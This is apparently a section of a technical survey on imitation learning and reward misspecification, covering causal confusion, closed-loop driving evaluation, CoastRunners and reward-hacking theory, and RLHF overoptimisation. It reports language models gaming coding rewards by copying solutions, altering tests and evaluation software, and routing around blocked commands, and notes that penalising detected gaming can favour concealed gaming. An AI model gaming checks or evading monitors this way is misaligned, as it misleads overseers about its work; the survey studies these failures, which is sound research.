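Researchers disagree about what goes wrong in the braking car. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) argue in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that the network mistakes an effect of braking for its cause. They imagine two identical networks that learn from the same driver. One sees the windscreen and dashboard, including a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other sees the same picture with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but the first learns to brake when the light is on and drives worse, even though it has more information.

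"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reports the same pattern in experiments. With the previous action printed as a small digit in the corner of the video game Pong, the cloned policy predicted held-out actions better but scored fewer points. The paper also cites driving experiments by Wang and colleagues in the game GTA V. A policy that saw the car's recent path had a lower held-out prediction error than one that did not (0.834 against 0.989), but it drove only 54% as far and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also had nearly twice as many collisions, although that count varied widely.

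As a remedy, they propose finding out which inputs the expert actually responds to. They train one network that can act while ignoring any chosen set of inputs. They then either run different versions of it in the environment or ask the expert about the states where the versions disagree most, and keep the inputs that work. On two simple control tasks, tens of trial runs recovered most of the lost performance. To reach similar rewards, DAgger needed hundreds of expert labels on one task and tens of thousands on the other. But asking the expert did not help on the Atari games, and the method needs inputs that already separate the relevant factors from each other.

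Spencer and colleagues reply that the car's problem is covariate shift, a change in how often each input occurs while the right response to it stays the same. Confounders make causal inference difficult when they are hidden influences on both the input and the action, but these experiments record the previous state and action, so nothing is hidden. They attribute the failure to limited data or a limited network. With unlimited data covering every situation, and a network able to represent the expert, cloning would learn to ignore the brake light, because the recordings would include enough moments when the driver let go of the pedal. They accept that more recordings would not help if a cause were missing from the record, such as a siren that the driver brakes for when the car has no microphone.

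The disagreement is narrower than the two diagnoses suggest, since de Haan and colleagues describe the mistaken causes as an effect of distributional shift. It matters for choosing a remedy, which could be to remove the misleading input or to make training cover the situations in which it misleads. The evidence is mixed. In some of de Haan and colleagues' tasks, the policy with the extra input caught up once it had many more demonstrations, as Spencer and colleagues would expect, but in others it failed completely. Spencer and colleagues report that stronger optimisation and different networks gave reasonable results when they repeated such experiments. But when they added the previous action to a simulated walker's inputs, its average reward still fell from 5,349 to 4,451, compared with 5,496 for the expert. The runs varied so much that the drop may be due to chance.

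### Three regimes of difficulty

Plain cloning often works despite the T²ε bound, and Spencer and colleagues explain this by sorting problems into three regimes.

| Regime | Can the policy represent the expert? | Do the expert's data cover the learner's states? | Extra cost of plain cloning | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Near zero with enough data | More demonstrations |
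| Goldilocks | No | Yes | At most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε | Reweighting the demonstrations |
| Hard | No | No | Up to T²ε | Asking the expert about the learner's states |

C is the largest ratio between how often the learner visits a state and how often the expert does. With T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 1, a ratio of 10 lowers the upper bound on the learner's extra loss from 100 to 10. In the Goldilocks regime, engineers can run the policy in a simulator to see which states it reaches, then reweight the demonstrations to match, as Ackermann and colleagues did with the training data of reward models. If the estimated weights are accurate, this reduces the extra loss to order Tε without querying the expert again.

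Spencer and colleagues then cloned experts on seven standard control benchmarks, using 25 demonstrations for each, and found that nearly all the benchmarks fall in the easy regime. On the pole-balancing task CartPole, the clone matched the expert's perfect score of 500. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it averaged 4,605 against the expert's 4,487. It fell furthest short on the four-legged Ant, scoring 3,353 against 4,186, though both scores varied widely between runs.

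This makes success on such benchmarks weak evidence about cars. The experts there are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning in the same simulator, so another network can represent them fairly easily, but a human driver may respond to things that the car's cameras don't record. The results also don't test the Goldilocks regime, which Spencer and colleagues speculate is common in real applications, because plain cloning did so well on these benchmarks that their reweighting method had almost nothing to improve.

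### Held-out error against performance in operation

Open-loop evaluation compares a policy's outputs with a recording. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy's actions move the car or robot and so determine its next input. Several recent studies report both, and the results often conflict.

In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with openpilot, a driver-assistance system already in use on real roads. They trained it further in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds recorded streets and renders the view from wherever the policy has driven. Their method is a version of DAgger in which a program with access to the map replaces the human expert. When the car drifts, the program draws a path back to the route, and the policy trains on that path. The other vehicles replay their recorded movements, so they do not react to the policy's driving.

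A scene counted as failed if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed at least four metres from its route corridor. Of 433 scenes, the original system failed 247. After further training on human recordings alone it failed 91, and after closed-loop training about 35. The first drop is partly because the original system could not receive a route and did not turn at intersections. The second drop is better evidence of what closed-loop training contributes. Without the training examples in which the car corrects its own drift, performance fell back close to the level reached by training on recordings.

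They also compared their policy with other driving models on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark that scores planned paths in recorded scenes.

| Model | Open-loop score (NAVSIM, out of 100) | Closed-loop score (AlpaSim, out of 1) | Failed scenes of 433 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 217 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 245 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 299 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 63 |
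| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | 35 |
| openpilot, as shipped | 82.0 | 0.377 | 247 |

DrivoR has the best open-loop score but fails half the scenes. The table somewhat exaggerates the benefit of closed-loop training, because only py123d_garage and Lao Siji trained on scenes from the same collection as the test. Gao, Liu and colleagues also used these 433 scenes to choose their training recipe, but a version of their policy came third in a public competition with a hidden test.

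The original openpilot had a problem similar to the latched brake. When it drove in the simulator, its planned speed decayed towards a stop. On another closed-loop benchmark, HUGSIM, it completed only 22% of its route on average. It also had the best collision-avoidance score of the seven models compared, because a stationary car has few collisions. To counter the slowing, the map program never gives the policy a target speed that would slow it down, and it raises the target where the car lags with nothing in its way. A separate set of rules handles braking for vehicles ahead.

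*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) gives the most direct comparison between held-out error and success. Cowling trained four kinds of policy to pick up a green ball with a cheap robot arm and drop it in a basket. He scored them on 25 held-out demonstrations and ran them 930 times on the real arm. Among policies trained on 200 demonstrations, those with lower held-out error tended to succeed less often, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between error and success. The policy with the lowest error overall, a Diffusion Policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts.

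In 96% of this policy's attempts, the arm never left its rest position. The demonstrations began with a short pause before the human moved the arm, so the policy learned from examples of keeping still at rest. When the arm keeps still, the policy receives almost the same image at the next step and keeps it still again. Tests on held-out demonstrations could not reveal this failure, because the human eventually moved the arm in each one. When Cowling cut the opening pauses from the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70, an improvement that the held-out scores did not predict.

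Cowling found that for SmolVLA, a pretrained policy, held-out error barely predicted whether the arm would start but strongly predicted success once it had started, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Four SmolVLA policies that differed only in their random seeds had held-out errors within about 1% of each other, but the arm started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten attempts.

These results come from one task on one arm, and the comparison across policies is uneven because Cowling scored some on predictions 24 steps long and others on predictions of up to 100. The room was also dimmer during the tests than during the demonstrations, so this external shift may have caused some of the failures. The gain from cutting the pauses is better supported because it does not depend on comparing different kinds of policy.

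Part of the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results may come from the way open-loop tests score plans rather than from unfamiliar states. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) points out that open-loop scores compare positions one at a time, so a planned path can lie close to the human's and still require accelerations that no car can produce. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that replanning more often does not necessarily close the gap unless the policy also gets useful feedback on its driving.

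Closed-loop training can bring back a kind of gaming that plain cloning rules out. Some methods adjust the policy by tracing each prediction error back through the simulated movements that led to it. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026), a study of vehicle motion prediction models, warns that a model trained this way may change an earlier prediction so that the next situation is easier to predict, instead of learning to recover from the mistake. The loss formula stays the same, but the model can now lower its loss by changing the situations on which it is tested.

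## A hand-written reward: how a rare exploit takes over the training data

The cloned car learned without a reward, but most reinforcement learning uses one that a designer wrote by hand. It may be a short formula, a set of software tests or the score of a game. Such a reward stays the same during training, and only the mix of rollouts changes.

CoastRunners is a video game in which players race boats around a course. They earn points only for hitting targets laid out beside the route, not for progress along it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score. The researchers had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along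 the track, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players without needing to finish the course.

In their article for Google DeepMind (2020), Krakovna and colleagues classify the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward, a partial reward like the one the Lego arm received for grasping. A shaping reward can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based. A potential-based reward assigns a number to every state and adds the change in that number to the agent's reward, so a fall in the number reduces the reward. Apart from discounting, a boat that returns to where it started then receives no net shaping reward, whereas the boat in CoastRunners received reward from the targets again on every lap.

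### How the exploit spreads

OpenAI's post describes the trained agent and not the course of its training, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose the boat's runs are of two kinds, racing and circling. Racing scores 1 and circling scores 1.2. At first the policy circles once for every thousand races. Each update multiplies the probability of each kind of run by exp(η × reward) and then rescales the two so that they add up to 1. (Here η is the size of the learning step, not the occupancy.)

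With η = 1, every update multiplies the odds of circling by e^0.2, or about 1.22. After n updates the odds are

odds(n) = (1/1000) · e^(0.2n).

They reach 1 when n = ln(1000)/0.2, which is about 35, and they reach 1,000 to 1 after about 70.

| Updates | Runs spent circling | Average score | Races finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.000 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 5.2% | 1.010 | 94.8% |
| 35 | 52.3% | 1.105 | 47.7% |
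| 50 | 95.7% | 1.191 | 4.3% |
| 70 | 99.9% | 1.200 | 0.1% |

As with the robot's rare exploit, a real algorithm must sample a circling run before it can reinforce circling, and a first batch of 100 runs has about a 90% chance of containing none. Once a circling run appears, it scores above the batch average, so the update makes circling more likely and the next batch tends to contain more of it. As circling becomes common, the average rises towards 1.2. Racing then scores below average, so the updates make it less likely.

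The exponential rule multiplies a behaviour's probability by the same factor however rare the behaviour is. In a plain policy-gradient method, a behaviour's influence on the update is proportional to its frequency, so rare behaviour grows more slowly. With the same step size and a policy that has one adjustable number for each kind of run, circling needs on average about 2,260 updates to grow from 0.1% to 1% of runs, about 240 more to reach 10%, and only 33 more to reach half. A designer who counted finished races would see the count barely change for most of the training and then fall sharply.

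Late in training, the policy may produce too little intended behaviour to learn from. Suppose the designer notices the problem after 70 updates of the exponential rule and changes the reward so that circling earns 0. Only about 8% of batches of 100 runs still contain a race, but the rule would make racing as common as circling again within eight updates. After 140 updates under the old reward, the odds of a race are about 1 to 1.4 billion. No practical batch would include one, so the corrected reward would have no racing to reinforce. The designer would probably have to restart from an earlier policy or add demonstrations.

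Whether an exploit spreads depends on how much spurious reward it gains as well as how much true quality it loses. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a flawed reward as α times true quality plus (1 − α) times a spurious feature. Under exponential weighting, a behaviour becomes more common whenever (1 − α) times its gain in spurious score exceeds α times its loss of true quality. With α = 0.9, it must gain more than nine points of spurious score for each point of quality it loses. If the spurious feature can't vary that much, the exploit dies out. In CoastRunners, the spurious score had no such limit because the targets kept reappearing.

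### When a proxy is safe to maximise

One might hope to write a proxy that is incomplete but never misleading. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this idea exact. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the expected return. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and no improvement in expected proxy return can lower expected true return. Racing and circling are a hackable pair in CoastRunners.

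The condition is demanding because expected return is linear in visit counts, which are the discounted occupancies from the Background section. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. For a given reward function, return rises fastest in the same direction at every point. The points for all stochastic policies, those that may choose their actions by chance, fill a solid region, so a point in its interior can move a small distance in any direction. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ even slightly, some small move from any interior point raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. This includes points for policies on which the proxy looks accurate.

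Skalse and colleagues prove this for environments with finitely many states and actions, and for rewards that depend only on the current step. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only in two trivial cases: one reward assigns every policy the same value, or both rank all policies identically. The result still holds when the set is restricted to policies that are close to optimal, or to policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain solid regions of the policy space.

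Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies in these environments, changes the result. For any true reward, and any finite set whose policies do not all have the same visit counts, some proxy is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean, where each clean room adds 1 to the true reward. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. Any gain on the proxy raises the true reward from the attic and bedroom by at least 1, and leaving the kitchen dirty can lower it by at most 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

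The safe proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act randomly. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. Even among deterministic policies, the theorem guarantees only that *some* unhackable proxy exists, and the designer may have chosen a different one. For example, the set containing only the racing boat and the circling boat is finite, but the game's score is still hackable on it.

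The definition also overstates the danger because it counts any badly ranked pair of policies, even if training would never move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing reward would count as hackable if it ignored solving climate change, though an agent is very unlikely to do that while learning to wash dishes. They stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. The result rules out a general guarantee that an imperfect proxy is safe, so the designer has to limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation.

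### Capability and sudden drops in true reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied which agents find the bad policies. They used four simulated environments: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards. Some gave a goal the wrong weight, some replaced it with a related measure, and one measured it in only part of the road network. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on a separate true reward.

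Their main experiments varied the size of the agent's neural network by two to four orders of magnitude. They also varied the number of training steps, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations, each in one environment. More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy reward and lower on the true reward. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

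In one traffic task, a policy controlled a car joining a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short average journeys, but the proxy reward measured average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but the passengers on the ramp stayed stuck and the average journey became longer.

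Most of these drops appeared between separately trained networks of different sizes, so they are not evidence of a takeover within one run. The Riverraid experiment on training time is more like the circling boat, because more training first raised both the proxy and true rewards and then lowered the true reward. Either kind of drop is hard to predict, because the proxy may work well in small networks or early in training.

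Pan and colleagues also measured how well each proxy correlated with the true reward for the same network early in training and at its highest proxy score. The correlation was lower for the trained policy, though usually still high. Both reward formulas stayed the same between the two checks, but the policy visited different situations. Agents also gamed proxies that correlated positively with the true reward, so even a strong correlation gave little protection.

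Some of the failures depend on what counts as the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, which counted as a failure because the true reward measured the cost of treatment. In the COVID task, larger networks kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low by acting early, but the true reward fell because it included a political penalty for imposing rules before the danger was visible. Many people would prefer both policies, so these failures are less clear than the car stuck on the ramp.

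### Coding tests as a reward

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems and argues that large pretrained models can make reward gaming worse. Anecdotes cannot show how often gaming occurs, but developers and outside evaluators have begun to publish counts for language models that write software.

These models often train on tasks taken from real software projects. Engineers restore a project to its state before a bug was fixed, ask the model to fix the bug, and reward it if the program passes a set of tests. A model can game this reward by finding the original fix, tailoring its code to the tests it can see, or interfering with the tests themselves.

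*Maco-RL* (2026) reports this effect in an early run that mixed several kinds of task. On a set of coding tasks, models copied solutions exposed in the environment in 12.33% of all attempts, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a positive reward. An attempt that copied was therefore about 5.3 times as likely to earn a positive reward as one that did not. Training reinforces rewarded attempts, so copying was overrepresented in the behaviour it reinforced. The engineers then removed the leaks they had found and protected the test files.

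Whether a shortcut spreads depends on how much reward it earns compared with other behaviours. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reviewed attempts by one of the team's models on training tasks after engineers had closed several leaks. The behaviours it counted gave the model a chance to game the tasks, but some may be innocent.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Attempts that passed the tests |
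|---|---|---|
| All attempts | | 60.0% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up a fix outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing code to suit the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Fitting code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Altering the tests' expected answers | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Altering the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |

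Retrieving solutions was uncommon but earned the highest reward, so further training would favour it most. Tampering earned a below-average reward. These are only correlations, however, and tampering may have earned less partly because the model resorted to it on problems it could not solve.

Other experiments measured the rate of gaming before and after training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small models in an environment built to allow gaming and found that the gaming carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems they had not trained on. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the rate on HumanEval rose from 4% in the original model to 41% after fine-tuning on examples followed by reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning.

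*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) ran a similar test with gpt-oss-20b, an openly available model. It measured gaming partly with tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by gaming. Earlier training meant to give the model a particular character did not prevent gaming. Both studies used environments with known loopholes, so they show what reinforcement does to an available exploit but provide little evidence about how many exploits ordinary training environments contain.

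Evaluators outside the laboratories usually see only the finished model. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports that an early version of OpenAI's model o3 gamed the score in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks. On a set of AI research tasks, where the model could often see the whole scoring function, it did so in about 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often. On one of those tasks, it gamed the score in every run. METR warns that its methods may have missed cases. The model received no reward for its scores in these tests, and METR treats the behaviour as evidence of what earlier training had reinforced.

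METR also contrasts o3 with the CoastRunners agent, which had no general knowledge of boats or races and could not have known what its designers intended. METR asked o3 ten times whether a plan it had produced to game a test followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no each time. Instructions made little difference on one task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists METR's reward-hacking rates for that task as 80% with the original prompt, 80% when the prompt asked o3 not to cheat, and 95% when it asked o3 to use only the intended methods. Each prompt was run 20 times, so the differences may be due to chance.

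Gaming rates for 2026 are high on some tests. Rogero's overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to game about 80% of its runs on an early version of one set of coding tasks. It also cites an audit by the software company Cursor, in which a model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on repair tasks and judged that 63% of the successes had retrieved a known solution. Neither rate measures how often the models game everyday work.

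Gaming shows no clear trend with capability. Rogero notes that some comparisons find more gaming by stronger models and others find less, with exceptions for particular developers. *EvilGenie* (2025) found gaming by all three commercial coding agents it tested, mostly on ambiguous problems. It also found a decline over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, but could not rule out that the gaming had moved to harder tasks. Such a shift would be consistent with the loop if strong models solve easy problems honestly, because an exploit then has no advantage on those problems.

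### Repairing the tests

When engineers close a loophole, they change the evaluator, so the reward is no longer fixed. *The Verification Horizon* reports that filtering out badly specified tasks and monitoring the model's behaviour cut the rate of gamed solutions from 28.57% to 0.56% across three sets of repair tasks, while the rate of legitimate solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both rates are shares of the same attempts, as they appear to be, the total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, and a team that watched only the test score would have mistaken the improvement for a setback.

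The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as the policy becomes more capable. Results from one laboratory cannot establish such a general claim, but fixes for exploits do often need repeating. The team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model on about 800,000 synthetic repair tasks and others taken from real projects. According to Rogero, when the team blocked certain actions that gave access to online code, the agents tried other commands to get around the block. Rogero also reports that OpenAI models exploited an internal software system for over two months during training. OpenAI patched the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models found another way to use the same system.

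Engineers can also subtract reward when a monitor detects gaming. METR advises against relying on this, because the monitor then becomes part of the evaluator. Gaming that the monitor misses earns more reward than gaming it catches, so training would favour hidden gaming, just as it favoured circling. METR prefers to use the monitor's findings to patch the scoring function, which removes the exploit's advantage without rewarding concealment.

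## Reward models trained on human preferences

To repair a written reward, engineers must find each loophole and work out a rule that closes it. People can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write such a rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare examples of the agent's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains on the predicted reward. As the agent trains, the mix of behaviour that the reward model scores changes. The reward model itself stays fixed, like the score in CoastRunners, unless engineers keep updating it.

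### From pairwise choices to a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied this method to Atari games and simulated robots. A person watches two clips of the agent, each lasting 1–2 seconds, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Contractors needed 3–5 seconds per pair. People found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

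The reward model assigns a number to every step. Let R_A and R_B be the sums of these numbers over clips A and B. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for inferring strengths from paired contests, turns the two sums into a prediction:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))).

Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. In the reward model, equal sums give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

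Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the sum of −log P over all comparisons, where P is the probability the model gave to the clip the person chose. Each comparison raises the chosen clip's total predicted reward relative to the other clip's, in proportion to 1 − P. A choice predicted at 5% therefore has 19 times the effect of one predicted at 95%. Because people sometimes press the wrong key, Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random, which caps every predicted probability at 95%.

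Because the formula depends only on differences in reward, adding the same amount to the reward of every step doesn't change its predictions when the clips are the same length. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread, then used an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to train the policy to maximise them.

Agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, for which no written reward existed, from 900 comparisons given in under an hour. Human judgement can also correct a bad written reward. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) found in *PEBBLE* that a simulated walker could earn the maximum score on a standard benchmark while using only one leg. After training with 200 human comparisons, it walked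 on both legs.

In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people judged clips covering less than 1% of the agent's experience. The reward model had to generalise from those judgements to score the rest, so its accuracy depended on which clips people had seen.

### Pong with labels from the start of training only

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to find out which mattered. In one version, they gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training, and the agents did poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

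The labels in this experiment came from the game's own score, so no human error was involved. Christiano and colleagues attribute the endless rallies to the changing state distribution. They say the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to behaviour that scored badly on the full reward. They do not report how often the rallies occurred, and their Atari results average only three runs per version.

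"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" doesn't explain why the reward model learned to penalize losing points but not to reward winning them. One possible explanation is that none of the early clips showed a point being won, since a beginner at Pong misses most balls and rarely wins a point. The reward model would then learn from the comparisons that losing a point is bad, say −1, but its reward for winning a point would stay at 0. An endless rally would earn the same total reward as a 21–0 victory. It would also be safer, because every point won leads to a new serve, and the agent might lose the next point.

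This reward model would be accurate on the beginner's play, and its mistake matters only once the policy can return the ball reliably. Until then, avoiding lost points and playing well require much the same improvements. The reward stays the same throughout, but the policy's own improvement leads it into the situations that the reward model scores wrongly.

### Fresh labels and stale rewards

The remedy is to keep collecting comparisons of the current policy's behavior. In the Pong example, people would soon compare a clip of a point being won with one of an endless rally. They would prefer the clip of the point being won, and the reward for winning would rise above zero.

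In their Atari experiments with human judges, Christiano and colleagues collected 500 comparisons from an untrained policy and about 5,000 more during training. The rate of new labels fell to half its initial value after 5 million steps and to a tenth after 45 million. This schedule gave the agent a usable reward early on and left some labels for situations it reached later. They trained the reward model only on the latest 3,000 labels so that older labels could not outweigh new ones.

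Fresh labels can cover only what the policy does. If the Pong agent never won a point, people would never see a clip of it winning one. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports this problem in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which random play achieves almost nothing. The agent made no progress with comparisons alone, but did much better when it started by imitating human demonstrations, which gave the judges something worth comparing. Lee and colleagues instead let the agent explore before any labelling began, with a bonus for reaching states unlike those it had already visited.

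Updating the reward model has a price, because the same action in the same situation may earn a different reward from one week to the next. This causes trouble for off-policy algorithms, because they reuse stored steps. Such an algorithm typically learns a value function Q, an estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s, by minimising the average of

(Q(s, a) − r − γ · V(s′))²

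over the stored steps. Here r is the stored reward, s′ is the next state and V(s′) is its estimated value. If r came from an earlier reward model, Q learns partly from an objective that the designers have since corrected.

Suppose the Pong agent has stored ten examples of the same winning shot, nine from when the reward model gave 0 for winning a point and one from after an update raised the reward to 1. Leaving aside later rewards, the value that minimises the average squared error is 0.1, so the agent would still treat winning as nearly worthless even though the current reward model scores it correctly.

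Christiano and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using on-policy algorithms, although these need far more experience. Lee and colleagues kept the old data and recomputed every stored reward each time they updated the reward model. In the example, all ten shots would then have a reward of 1. This relabelling significantly improved performance on a simulated four-legged robot, averaged over ten runs. Ibarz and colleagues stored no rewards and had their reward model compute each one from the stored observation whenever the algorithm needed it.

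Relabelling corrects the stored rewards, but the policy and value function still reflect the old reward, and only further training can change that. A rising reward curve also becomes harder to interpret, because the rise may come from a change in the policy or in the reward model.

### How far a fixed reward model can be pushed

Working with language models in 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how much training a given reward model could withstand, which the Pong result had not shown. Human labels would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers, and then optimised policies against these smaller models.

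Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy, and let R(d) be the gain in true reward. For reinforcement learning, the results fitted the curve

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d* = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β · d*. The gain is back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, and beyond it the trained policy is worse than the one it started from.

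Gao and colleagues also studied best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, generates n answers and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. The curve for this method was R(d) = d · (α − β · d). They chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had.

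"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" interprets α and β as reflecting two kinds of error. Noise in the reward model lowers α because it wastes part of the optimisation, even close to the starting policy. β mostly reflects how the reward model behaves outside its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may continue to reward length after extra length has stopped helping. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could be optimised further before the true reward fell.

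In the paper's main setting, a KL penalty made training settle closer to the initial policy but did not raise the true reward at any given distance from it. Stopping early would have worked just as well. This finding may depend on the training settings, according to the paper.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits their results when the language model GPT-4 judges the answers. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality.

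These curves describe a reward model trained on a single batch of labels. Aouad and colleagues derived the logarithmic limit for the same case and left collecting labels during training to future work.

Gao and colleagues did extend their own formula to repeated rounds of labelling. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances of the rounds add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gain is

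R(d) = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k).

New rounds therefore reduce the loss from unfamiliar behaviour but do not change the loss from noise. The table uses invented values, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2.

| Total distance d | KL divergence for one round | Gain with one round | Gain with four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.0 | 5.6 |
| 30 | 900 | −2.4 | 5.9 |
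| 40 | 1,600 | −5.5 | 5.6 |

With one round, the gain peaks at about 1.5, near d = 7.4. With four rounds, both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs are four times as large, because the formula assumes that each round works as well as the one before. The rounds also have to be short. Four rounds that each cover a distance of 20 would gain almost nothing, because each would run far past its peak. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds and called for experiments.

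### Four rounds of retraining

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi alternated between training a reward model and training a language model against it, for four rounds. The language model, or policy, had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a reward model with 7 billion replaced the human judges. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the 7-billion-parameter model chose the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly every version of the experiment with eight random seeds.

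In the first round, the true reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and fell below that of the starting policy. By the fourth round, policies that were reset to the starting policy each round kept a positive gain even at such KL divergences. The gap between predicted and true reward narrowed with each round.

Wolf and colleagues compared training the reward model on labels from the newest round only, on a sample of 1,000 labels from all rounds, and on all the labels pooled together. Pooling worked best, and the sample did only slightly better than the newest labels alone. This suggests that pooling helped mainly by supplying more data, 4,000 comparisons by the last round instead of 1,000. The result is therefore weak evidence against dropping the oldest labels, as Christiano and colleagues did to keep their reward model focused on current behaviour.

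The version that used only the newest labels is the better test of whether fresh labels themselves help. Its round-four reward model was trained on the same number of comparisons as its round-one model, but the collapse did not occur, so the benefit must have come largely from which answers the judge compared. Some of the improvement with pooled labels may be specific to small datasets. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, and Wolf and colleagues began with about 1,000.

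The improvements shrank after about three rounds, and every version tested still showed some overoptimisation after four. Once the policy had moved far enough from the answers in the training data, the spread of predicted rewards again drifted away from the spread of true rewards, including in the later rounds. Averaging the reward models from all rounds worked no better than using the latest one when the models were small, but came close to pooling the labels when they were larger.

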